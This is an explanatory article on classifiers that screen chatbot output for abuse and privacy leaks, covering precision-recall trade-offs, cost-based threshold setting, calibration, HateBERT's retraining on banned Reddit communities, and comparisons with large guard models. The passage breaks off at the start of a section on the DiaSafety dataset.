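# Classifiers that screen generated text for abuse and privacy violations: HateBERT, recall-first filtering and over-blocking

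## How an output filter works and how its errors are counted

An output filter is a classifier that reads the text a language model has generated and decides whether anyone may see it. Companies that run chatbots and writing tools use output filters to hold back inappropriate responses, meaning replies that insult someone, give away private information, or otherwise break the operator's policy. The filter is separate from the generator and usually much smaller. Many filters are encoders, which are language models such as BERT that turn text into numbers for classification and do not write text. Developers take an encoder already trained on general language and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on examples that people have labelled acceptable or inappropriate. HateBERT, an encoder retrained on abusive Reddit posts, gives them a starting point closer to the task. Other filters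 are guard models, which are full language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, trained to judge whether prompts or replies are safe.

Every filter lets some inappropriate replies through and blocks some acceptable ones (over-blocking). A designer who worries more about missing inappropriate replies can set the filter to flag anything even slightly suspicious and accept the false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common inappropriate replies are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and it is hard to judge by intuition.

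### From reply to decision

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a noisy neighbour, and the generator's draft contains a slur. The operator's software holds the draft and passes it to the filter. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Polish filter in which an encoder of 124 million parameters turns the text into a list of 768 numbers. One more layer turns those into five numbers, one each for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and a sigmoid function converts each of these to a score between 0 and 1. The software flags the text if any score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

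A guard model has no such scoring layer, since it answers in words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual workaround. The software measures how likely the model is to give each of the two possible answers, "safe" and "unsafe", and rescales the two values so that they sum to one. The rescaled value for "unsafe" is the score.

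A filter scores a text and then decides, as a separate step, whether to block it. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, finds the same two steps in most machine-learning systems that make hard decisions. Because the steps are separate, an operator can move the blocking threshold without retraining the model. Commercial services offer this control. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters* give each reply separate scores for the probability and severity of harm in each harm category, and the operator can block from "low" upwards, from "medium" upwards, only at "high", or never. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is off. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* gives medium severity as the default.

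The last step is to show the reply or block it. On Google's service, the application receives an error instead of the blocked reply. Some filters act before the reply is complete. ResponseGuard, which Na (2026) presents in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, rescores the answer after each sentence and stops the generator once the score reaches the threshold. This requires a classifier fast enough to run many times per answer.

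### Counting the outcomes

By convention a "positive" is an inappropriate text, so a positive is bad news. Each reply ends in one of four ways. The filter blocks an inappropriate reply (a true positive, TP) or shows it (a false negative, FN, or simply a miss). It blocks an acceptable reply (a false positive, FP, or false alarm) or shows it (a true negative, TN). Four ratios follow:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inappropriate replies that the filter flags.
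- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged replies that really are inappropriate.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of acceptable replies that the filter flags.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all replies, the share of replies that are inappropriate to begin with.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, 200 of them inappropriate, and its operator could screen them with either of two filters. Filter A is the recall-first choice.

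| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Inappropriate replies blocked (TP) | 190 | 140 |
| Inappropriate replies shown (FN) | 10 | 60 |
| Acceptable replies blocked (FP) | 980 | 98 |
| Acceptable replies shown (TN) | 8,820 | 9,702 |
| Precision | 16% | 59% |

Filter A has a false-positive rate of 10%, meaning it blocks a tenth of acceptable replies. Because acceptable replies outnumber inappropriate ones by 49 to 1, it wrongly blocks about five replies for every inappropriate one generated, and about five of every six replies it blocks are acceptable.

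### What a mistake costs, and who pays

A miss can hurt the reader if the reply contains a slur. It can also hurt someone outside the conversation if the reply reveals their address or medical history.

The consequences of false alarms vary more. In the mildest case, the software has the generator produce another reply and the user waits a little longer. Without a second attempt, the user loses a good answer. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told one customer that the default filters can block legitimate text, especially text with personal information, and that the fix was to build a custom filter. When the text is somebody's own speech, a false alarm silences the speaker, and some speakers may be silenced more than others. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters on Taiwanese prompts, examined 21 false alarms from the strict mode of the guard model Qwen3Guard and found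 that 18 concerned politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. False alarms can also reduce recall indirectly, because a filter catches nothing once users switch it off. Wróbel and colleagues built their filter for precision because they expect frequent false alarms to erode trust until users switch the safety features off.

Assigning costs to these errors is uncomfortable, but any choice of threshold does so implicitly. To keep the costs consistent, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends measuring them all from the same baseline. For a filter, the cost of a false alarm is then the difference between showing and blocking the same acceptable reply, and the cost of a miss is the difference between blocking and showing the same inappropriate one. A Microsoft study, discussed later, measured costs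 in a working product.

The choice between filters depends only on the ratio of the weights given to a miss and a false alarm. Let a false alarm have a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of m. Filter A's total is then 10m + 980 and Filter B's is 60m + 98. Filter A avoids 50 misses but raises 882 more false alarms, so it has the lower total only if m is more than 882/50, or about 17.6. With m = 20, the totals are 1,180 for A and 1,298 for B.

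A third option is to run no filter, which lets all 200 inappropriate replies through at a cost of 200m. Ferrer recommends checking any classifier against such a baseline by dividing its cost by that of the best policy that ignores the input. Filter A fails this check when m is below about 5.2, because its 980 false alarms then cost more than the 190 misses it prevents. Filter B passes when m exceeds 0.7.

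### The base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate each describe one class of text, so they hold steady when the mix changes, provided the texts within each class stay alike. Precision does not. Writing r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The break-even price between the two filters moves as well.

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B | A is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
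|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 0.36 false alarms |
| 20% | 70% | 95% | 1.4 |
| 2% | 16% | 59% | 17.6 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 180 |

The top row shows what a developer sees on a test set that is half inappropriate text, where Filter A looks excellent. The lower rows are closer to ordinary traffic. Wróbel and colleagues ran several filters on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish user prompts, and two of them behaved much like Filter A. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 9.3% and a precision of 13.6%, while a small Qwen3Guard had a false-positive rate of 17.2% and a precision of 11.4%. They calculated the false-positive rates by dividing false positives by all prompts, not just the safe ones, which makes little difference when unsafe prompts are rare. The filters can be compared only roughly, because annotators judged each one by its own policy and the policies differ.

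### Why an F-score cannot stand in for costs

Researchers often boil precision and recall down to one number, the F-beta score:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. With β = 2, the result is F2, which people often call recall-weighted. F2 can still favor the wrong filter for a designer who fears misses. In the running example, F2 is 0.48 for Filter A and 0.67 for Filter B, although A is the better choice if one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

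Ferrer's algebra shows where this comes from. In terms of counts,

1 − F_β = (β²·FN + FP) / (β²·(TP + FN) + TP + FP).

The numerator is a weighted total of errors in which a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as β². F2 therefore counts a miss as 4 false alarms, whatever weight the operator thinks it should have. With that weighting, Filter B is better because its total is lower, 338 against 1,020.

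Setting β² to the true weight of a miss relative to a false alarm does not fully fix the measure. The denominator contains TP + FP, the number of texts the filter flags, so of two filters whose errors do equal harm, the one that flags more gets the better score. The two filters in the example are close enough in total harm for this to change their ranking. Suppose a miss is as bad as 16 false alarms and the designer sets β = 4. Filter B's errors are equivalent to 1,058 false alarms and Filter A's to 1,140, yet Filter A has the higher F4 score, 0.74 to 0.69.

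F-scores also flatter useless filters on lopsided test sets. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested Polish filters on a split of 333 prompts, 322 of which concerned crime. A rule that marks every prompt as crime and does nothing else scored an F1 of 0.910, with all category decisions pooled. Bielik Guard, with thresholds tuned for the occasion, scored 0.903. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against the F-beta score altogether and recommends expected cost, which is the average cost per text:

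expected cost = c_FN · b · (1 − r) + c_FP · (1 − b) · f,

where c_FN is the price of a miss and c_FP the price of a false alarm. It does force the operator to write the two prices down, and that seems to me the main reason people avoid it.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Filters A and B could be the same classifier at two thresholds, so the next step is to find the best threshold directly. This is simple if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 5% of replies with a score of 0.05 are inappropriate.

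Take a reply whose calibrated score is p. If the software blocks it, the reply was acceptable with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP. If the software shows it, the expected cost is p·c_FN. Blocking is the cheaper action when (1 − p)·c_FP ≤ p·c_FN, which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan derives this threshold in a slightly more general form that also assigns losses to correct decisions. When a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The operator should then block a reply that is 95% likely to be fine. This is right on average, even though it looks absurd for any single reply. For the same reason, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

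*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms for harmless questions that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, the importance of a single miss depends on the base rate b, the share of texts that are attack requests. Leaving the harmless lookalikes aside, one miss counts as much as 0.1·(1 − b)/b false alarms, which is 4.9 at a base rate of 2% and about 100 at one in a thousand. A single miss can therefore count for much more than a single false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

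### Weighting the training loss

A developer can also build the costs into training. The usual loss for a two-class filter is cross-entropy, and the weighted version multiplies the terms for inappropriate examples by a factor w:

L = −(1/N) · Σ [ w·y·log q + (1 − y)·log(1 − q) ],

where N is the number of examples, y is 1 for an inappropriate text and 0 for an acceptable one, and q is the filter's score. Consider all texts that look alike to the filter and are inappropriate with probability p. Their expected loss is −[w·p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q)]. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

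q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p).

This q reaches 0.5 exactly when w·p = 1 − p, or p = 1/(1 + w). So training with the positives weighted by w and using a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions as training without weights and using a threshold of 1/(1 + w) on a calibrated score. With w = 20, that threshold is again 1/21.

The equivalence assumes a model that can fit the true probabilities, and real training only approximates them. Elkan argued that rebalancing the examples does little for standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and he advised developers to train on the data as they are and set the threshold afterwards. His argument does not settle the matter for an encoder, which is a neural network. Górski and colleagues tested class weighting on an encoder and found that it raised their filter's F1 on familiar text, but lowered it on unfamiliar prompts and made the calibration worse. An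 operator who changes their mind about how serious each kind of error is can also adjust the threshold in a minute, without retraining the model.

### When the formula gives the wrong threshold

All of this depends on calibration, and Liu and colleagues found that nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 were poorly calibrated. They grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct, and averaged the gaps. On replies, the average gap was 11.4 percentage points for the best model and 28 for the worst. Several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 changes few decisions, so the threshold gives the operator little control.

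A filter that was well calibrated on its training data will still give wrong probabilities if the base rate is different in use. Suppose half the training texts were inappropriate, but only 2% of replies in use are. Elkan's correction multiplies the odds from the score, p/(1 − p), by the odds of the new base rate and divides by the odds of the old one. Here that means dividing by 49, so a score of 0.5 stands for a real probability of 2%. To block at a real probability of 1/21, or about 0.048, the operator must set the threshold at 0.71. An operator who enters 0.048 without the correction will block replies that have about one chance in a thousand of being inappropriate. The correction assumes that only the mix has changed, and that inappropriate replies in use look like the inappropriate examples in training.

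The data used to fit a filter's thresholds can greatly change how many safe texts it flags. Górski and colleagues first fitted their filter's thresholds on a benchmark in which 505 of 520 prompts concerned crime. The crime threshold came out at 0.025, and the filter flagged every safe text they gave it. After they refitted the same model on a mixed set with plenty of safe text, it flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its F1 on the hard benchmark, averaged over categories, fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

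A good threshold can stop working well when the underlying language model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that use a language model's internal states. In the worst case, a model update raised the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%, even though the ranking of texts barely changed.

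If the ranking is sound, the remedy is fairly simple. The operator collects a labelled sample of real traffic, tries each possible threshold on it, adds up the harm from the errors at each one, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. The sample needs enough inappropriate texts to count misses, so at a base rate of 2% the operator must also label many harmless ones.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

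Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. Two versions of Bielik Guard illustrate the trade-off because, according to Wróbel and colleagues, they differ only in a correction to the threshold for crime. On a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime prompts, the correction cut recall from 70.2% to 55.7%. On the 3,000 ordinary prompts, it raised precision from 67% to 78%. The published percentages imply that the older version flagged 110 of these prompts, 74 of them correctly, and the newer one flagged 85, 66 of them correctly. The correction therefore removed 17 false alarms and 8 correct flags. By these counts, it was worthwhile only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, which is a low weight to give a miss in a safety filter. However, the counts are small, and they leave out the benefit to user trust.

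A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. *TWGuard* describes a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on Taiwanese text. The original model missed 58 of 133 unsafe test prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of 532 safe ones. The fine-tuned model missed 8 and wrongly flagged 1. Changing the original model's threshold probably would not have achieved this, because the model did not recognise much of the local slang. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the gain on other Taiwanese text may be smaller.

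The same developers also trained a variant on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and it missed 5 unsafe texts and raised 5 false alarms. Judging by those few texts, the variant is the better filter on the test set if a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If 2% of texts were unsafe, a miss would have to be more than about 16 times as bad.

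## HateBERT: a language model retrained on abusive Reddit posts

HateBERT is a BERT model that researchers in Groningen, Turin and Passau trained further on abusive text. Google trained the original BERT on ordinary text without human labels and released it in 2018. During training, software hides some of the words in a passage, and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling each gap. For a hidden word w, the loss is −log P(w | the rest of the passage), which is small when the model gives the true word a high probability. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

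To fill the gap in "the neighbours kept us ___ all night", BERT uses the words on both sides. Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025), in *From BERT to Qwen*, contrast this with models that generate text, which predict each word only from the words before it. Using both sides suits a classifier, which has the whole text before it decides. The standard English BERT has about 110 million parameters and turns each word, or piece of a word, into 768 numbers.

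### More training, on banned communities

BERT's original training text was mostly books and Wikipedia, where insults are rare. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, therefore trained the model further on Reddit posts, using the same task of predicting missing words, a step called continued pretraining. The posts, collected in the Reddit Abusive Language English dataset (RAL-E), come from communities that Reddit banned for hosting or promoting offensive, abusive or hateful content. The team trained on 1,478,348 messages, or about 43 million tokens (words and pieces of words), and went through them 100 times, which took 18 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics card.

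Caselli and colleagues decided against gathering abusive text by searching for swear words and slurs, a simpler method, because it would miss a lot of useful material. Only 260,815 messages in RAL-E, about 17%, contain a word from the list of strongly offensive terms that they used as a check, so a keyword search would have missed the rest. Some of the rest must be harmless, since Reddit banned whole communities and nobody judged the messages one by one. That probably matters little, because gap-filling needs no labels.

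Retraining changed the model's predictions. For "Women are ___", plain BERT's top prediction was "excluded", with a probability of 7.5%. HateBERT's was "stupid", at 18.8%, followed by "dumb" and "idiots". But the Reddit posts were both more informal and more hostile than BERT's original training text. The team did not retrain a second BERT on harmless Reddit posts, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from learning slang and how much from learning abuse.

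RAL-E is also very lopsided. By the paper's counts, about 98% of its messages come from one community, r/fatpeoplehate, while r/misogyny contributed 390. The ten most frequent offensive terms include "ham" and "lazy". Caselli and colleagues call the imbalance a known issue and had collected about 1.3 million more messages to correct it.

### From filling gaps to flagging text

The version of HateBERT that most people download can't flag abusive text. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Caselli, Basile and colleagues list this base model in *hateBERT* under the heading "Fill-Mask" and keep the versions fine-tuned for classification elsewhere. Someone who loads the base model as a classifier gets an output layer with random weights, so its scores are meaningless. Turning the base model into a working filter takes five more steps.

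1. Clean and tokenise the text. Caselli's team replaced user names and web addresses with placeholders, turned emojis into words and set a maximum length of 100 tokens. The tokeniser splits any word that BERT's vocabulary lacks into pieces and puts a special marker at the start of the text.
2. Run the tokens through the model and keep the 768 numbers that it produces for the opening marker. They serve as a summary of the whole text.
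3. Add an output layer. In its simplest form it computes score = σ(w·h + b), where h is the summary, w is a list of 768 weights, b is one more number, and σ is the sigmoid function.
4. Train on labelled examples, with a loss such as cross-entropy. The training adjusts the weights of the whole model as well as the new layer. Caselli's team went through each training set five times in batches of 32, which for 13,240 tweets means about 2,000 updates.
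5. Choose a threshold on labelled texts that played no part in the training.

The 100-token limit suits tweets. Chatbot replies are often longer, and a filter with that setting never reaches the end of them.

The last step, setting the threshold, can matter as much as the choice of model. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) used 200 labelled texts per dataset to pick thresholds for several classifiers. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the new threshold raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable texts) from .674 to .718 on one dataset but lowered it from .719 to .709 on another. Their samples included plenty of hateful texts, whereas 200 random chatbot replies might contain only a handful of inappropriate ones.

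### Results under three definitions of abuse

Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT in the same way on three sets of labelled tweets. In OffensEval 2019, the positive class is offensive language, which includes any profanity as well as veiled or direct insults. AbusEval has the same tweets, but its positive class includes only those that use hurtful language to insult or offend a person or group, so profanity alone does not qualify. HatEval's positive class is narrower still and includes only hate against migrants and women.

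The table gives the average macro F1 over five training runs, with the standard deviation. The last two columns are reconstructed from the published scores. If a classifier makes E errors in total, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + E) for the positive class and 2TN/(2TN + E) for the acceptable class, where TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives. These two scores and the known class sizes determine the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. The results are approximate because the published scores are averages.

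| Dataset | BERT, macro F1 | HateBERT, macro F1 | BERT, recall and false-positive rate | HateBERT, recall and false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | .803 ± .006 | .809 ± .008 | 71%, 11% | 71%, 10% |
| AbusEval | .727 ± .008 | .765 ± .006 | 48%, 7% | 60%, 8% |
| HatEval | .480 ± .008 | .516 ± .007 | 98%, 80% | 98%, 76% |

On OffensEval the gain is .006, no larger than the spread between runs of the same model, so it may be due to chance. The other two gains are several times the spread. The AbusEval gain is the useful one for a filter because HateBERT caught roughly 21 more of the 178 abusive test tweets than BERT did and raised only about 11 more false alarms.

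HateBERT fine-tuned on HatEval would be unusable as a filter because it flags about three quarters of the acceptable tweets, even though its F1 score for the positive class (.645) would have been second best in the original competition. The training and test sets are both about 42% hateful, so a shift in the base rate cannot be the cause of the over-flagging. Caselli and colleagues write that models fine-tuned from HateBERT do not over-produce positive labels, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

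### When the labels do not match the policy

An operator rarely has thousands of replies labelled under its own policy, so it may be tempted to fine-tune on a public dataset and hope the classifier also works on its own data. Caselli and colleagues tested how well classifiers transfer by training on each of three datasets and testing on the other two. These results matter more for a safety filter than the ones above, because the filter will screen text that nobody labelled under the training set's rules.

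| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, precision | BERT, recall | HateBERT, precision | HateBERT, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | AbusEval | .510 | .685 | .553 | .696 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | .479 | .771 | .480 | .767 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | .776 | .420 | .836 | .404 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | .545 | .571 | .565 | .567 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | .540 | .220 | .473 | .183 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | .438 | .241 | .365 | .191 |

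When HateBERT is trained on AbusEval and tested on OffensEval, 84% of the tweets it flags are offensive, but it misses 60% of the offensive tweets. Most of this follows from the datasets' different definitions. Of the 240 offensive tweets in the test set, 178 are also abusive. A perfect detector of abuse would rightly ignore the rest, which are merely profane, so its recall on OffensEval would be 74%. HateBERT finds only about 60% of abusive tweets, and 60% of 74% is 44%, close to the .404 in the table. Precision stays high because nearly all abusive tweets are also offensive.

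Training on narrow labels leads to many misses if the operator's policy is broad. On the OffensEval test set, HateBERT trained on AbusEval catches 97 offensive tweets and raises 19 false alarms. Trained on OffensEval, it catches about 171 and raises about 62. The broader OffensEval labels are the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and most operators of a safety filter would consider a miss far worse than that.

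Training on HatEval gives the worst result, with a recall of .183 on OffensEval. HateBERT then catches 44 of the 240 offensive tweets and raises 49 false alarms. HatEval labels insults against anyone but migrants and women as acceptable, so the classifier learned to let them through. The same training led it to flag three quarters of the acceptable tweets in HatEval's own test set. Every HatEval tweet belongs to a collection about women or migrants, and the classifier may react to those subjects more than to hostility. That would explain both results, but the paper does not test it.

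Recall suffers less when the training labels are broader than the definition being tested. With OffensEval training, HateBERT still finds about 70% of the abusive tweets in AbusEval, though it also wrongly flags roughly 100 of the 682 acceptable ones. A developer who is worried about missing abuse should therefore look for training labels at least as broad as the policy. Even OffensEval is too narrow for many chatbots. None of the three definitions covers private information, so a filter trained on them can't be expected to stop a polite reply that contains someone's home address.

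Caselli and colleagues conclude from the table that HateBERT transfers better than BERT, particularly from broad labels to narrow ones. That is fair if precision matters most, but HateBERT's recall is lower than BERT's in five of the six rows, which is a drawback for a recall-first filter. In the AbusEval-to-OffensEval row, HateBERT has 4 more misses and 10 fewer false alarms than BERT, so BERT is better if a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A difference of four tweets is very weak evidence, and a lower threshold might reverse the order, but the paper gives only one operating point for each model.

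HateBERT has no clear lead in later results either. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) collects published scores on implicit hate, which is expressed through hints and stereotypes instead of slurs. In 12 comparisons where only the starting model differed, HateBERT beat BERT in 7 and lost in 5. Its macro F1 ranged from 1.5 points below BERT's to 2.8 points above.

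Caselli and colleagues warn that classifiers learn the biases of the people who label their training data, which they consider a particular problem for offensive language. They also warn that the datasets leave out the conversation around each message, so annotators judged it by its surface wording. A filter for chatbot replies has access to the user's question, but a classifier trained on isolated tweets has never learned to use one, which is a reason to label replies in context. The team advises that people always supervise these tools. An automatic output filter goes against that advice unless someone reviews a sample of its decisions.

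### Small encoders against large language models

HateBERT dates from 2021, and a developer today could instead give a large language model the policy and ask whether a text violates it. But an encoder like HateBERT often still performs better on the kind of text it was trained on. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random acceptable one. On Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, a fine-tuned BERT reached .869. Eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, given only a prompt, scored between .60 and .70.

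Paschalides and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and a smaller encoder, DistilBERT. After fine-tuning on a collection, DistilBERT had a macro F1 of .80 to .82 on that collection's test set. GPT-6 Sol, given a written definition and no training examples, scored .682 on Measuring Hate Speech and .776 on HateXplain, which consists of posts from Twitter and Gab. It was well ahead, at .897, on a collection that people had written to fool classifiers. Part of DistilBERT's lead on the other collections must come from learning the annotators' habits, which helps an operator only if the annotators applied that operator's policy.

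Like HateBERT, other encoders do worse on unfamiliar text. DistilBERT trained on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset scored only .273 on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that test specific abilities, such as telling a slur from a quotation of one. A filter that flags nothing would score .238. Girón and colleagues found a smaller drop. Their BERT averaged an AUC of .742 on four other collections, while the large models fine-tuned on the same comments averaged between .85 and .91.

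Large models can have this advantage without generating text. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned NV-Embed, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted to work like an encoder. On tweets from the collection used for fine-tuning, it barely beat the best BERT-type method, with a macro F1 of 81.2 against 80.6. On a different collection, the scores were 77.0 and 67.9. Ordinary generative models of similar size, fine-tuned on the same tweet collection, did not beat the best BERT-type methods on it.

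Broader training data can also help. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a single 4-billion-parameter model on 36 English hate-speech datasets. It averaged 70.3 over 17 tasks. The best published systems for each task, many of them BERT-type encoders, averaged 68.5, and a prompted GPT-5-mini averaged 55.3. The same training failed on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which averaged 29.4, partly because it often answered yes-or-no questions with something else. An encoder with an output layer avoids this problem because it always returns a score.

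In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to give encoders broad coverage by training them on 67,000 machine-written examples about 34 groups of people. The table compares two of these encoders with larger models that had no such training, on three collections of human-written posts. The first three columns are F1 scores in percent.

| Model | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Texts per second |
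|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.5 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 3,200 |
| DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 520 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 5.4 |

DeBERTa-v3 is well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on HateXplain and slightly ahead on the other two, although it had trained on none of these collections. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports an even closer result after fine-tuning, with an accuracy of .931 for the encoder RoBERTa and .932 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b on posts from a white supremacist forum. People wrote all these texts. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests HateBERT and others on machine-written hate, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) finds that detectors do much better on machine-written hate than on human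 writing.

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the encoders and the Llama models ran on one A100 graphics card, while Claude ran over the internet with 16 requests at a time. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, was unexpectedly slower than a model almost nine times its size. But BERT was several hundred times faster than Claude, a gap too large for the set-up to explain. At these rates, BERT would process the study's test sets, about 73,000 texts in all, in 23 seconds, while Claude would take nearly four hours and cost $112.

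For an output filter, the delay on each reply may matter more than the total delay. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol took 1.4 seconds per text. A user would wait that much longer for every answer, and several times that if the filter rescored the reply after each sentence. The model cost $1.18 per thousand texts, so screening a million chatbot replies a day would cost about $1,180 daily.

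An encoder on the operator's own hardware also keeps users' conversations away from an outside company, and it changes only when the operator changes it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change the weights without changing the model's name. The GPT models in the study returned only a label, not a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. On HateXplain, the cheaper of the two, GPT-5.6 Luna, caught 94% of hateful posts with a precision of 49%, while GPT-6 Sol caught 78% with a precision of 64%. An operator who wanted a balance between those two results would have to rewrite the prompt and measure again.

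Operators can combine the two kinds of model. Paschalides and colleagues used Laya, a large-encoder classifier that takes about 48 milliseconds per text, and sent the 20% of texts with its least certain predictions to GPT-6 Sol. Macro F1 rose from .658 to .729 on the texts written to fool classifiers, and by about three points on each of two other collections. Sending the same share to GPT-5.6 Luna instead made the results on HateXplain worse than using Laya alone.

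## Labelling chatbot replies: ToxiChat, DiaSafety and a Russian dataset

HateBERT's classifiers were trained on single tweets, but a chatbot's reply always follows an earlier message. "I agree with you" is harmless on its own but abusive after a remark that some ethnic group should be driven out of the country. A classifier trained on isolated posts lets this reply through because it has learned to detect hostile wording, and the reply contains none.

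An encoder can read the user's message and the reply together. The software joins the two texts into one sequence with a marker between them, so the encoder represents the word "agree" differently after a racist remark than after a comment on the weather. Fine-tuning works as it does for single tweets, but the training examples must include harmless replies to hateful messages, because otherwise the classifier can score well using only the user's message.

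### ToxiChat

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, built ToxiChat from 2,000 Reddit threads written in 2019. They picked half at random. Offensive language is rare in random samples, so they chose the other half from threads in which a BERT classifier had rated the last comment at least 70% likely to be offensive. They then generated two replies to each thread, one with DialoGPT, a small chatbot model trained on Reddit, and one with GPT-3.

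Five crowd workers labelled each thread, marking every comment and reply as offensive or safe. Offensive meant toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer intended it. The workers also marked whether each reply agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. These stance labels help to identify replies like "I agree with you". Of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment, the workers marked 90.7% as offensive.

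Of human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT wrote 179 offensive replies and GPT-3 wrote 389. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's contained anything from a list of 378 profane words and patterns, so a filter using that list would have missed nearly all of them.

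Any two workers gave the same offence label 82.8% of the time and the same stance label 85.1% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because most comments are safe and neutral, and workers who guessed would often agree too. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In ToxiChat it was 0.42 for offence and 0.22 for stance. By back-calculation, the workers disagreed on 17% of offence labels, compared with about 30% expected by chance, and on 15% of stance labels, compared with about 19%. Agreement on offence was lower for the chatbots' replies (0.32) than for human ones (0.45), probably because many of the chatbots' replies made little sense.

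The team labelled a text offensive if at least two of the five workers answered "yes" or "maybe". On 40 threads that an in-house annotator labelled carefully, the combined labels matched the annotator's well, with an F1 of 0.91 for offence and 0.94 for stance. This suggests that combining several unreliable votes can give a fairly reliable label.

Classifiers did much worse. The best offence classifier, a version of DialoGPT that read the whole thread, had an F1 of 0.71. On chatbot replies, the only texts an output filter would judge, it scored 0.67 on GPT-3's and 0.49 on DialoGPT's. The best stance classifier had a macro F1 of 0.53, mostly from recognising neutral replies. Its F1 was 0.35 for agreement and 0.32 for disagreement, too low for a filter that has to catch agreement with hateful remarks.

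BERT, which read each comment alone, had an F1 of 0.61 for offence. A DialoGPT classifier with the same training data, which also read the preceding comments, had 0.69. DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit probably accounts for much of the difference, because the gain was larger on the first post of each thread (0.60 to 0.74), which has nothing before it, than on replies (0.61 to 0.67).

### DiaSafety

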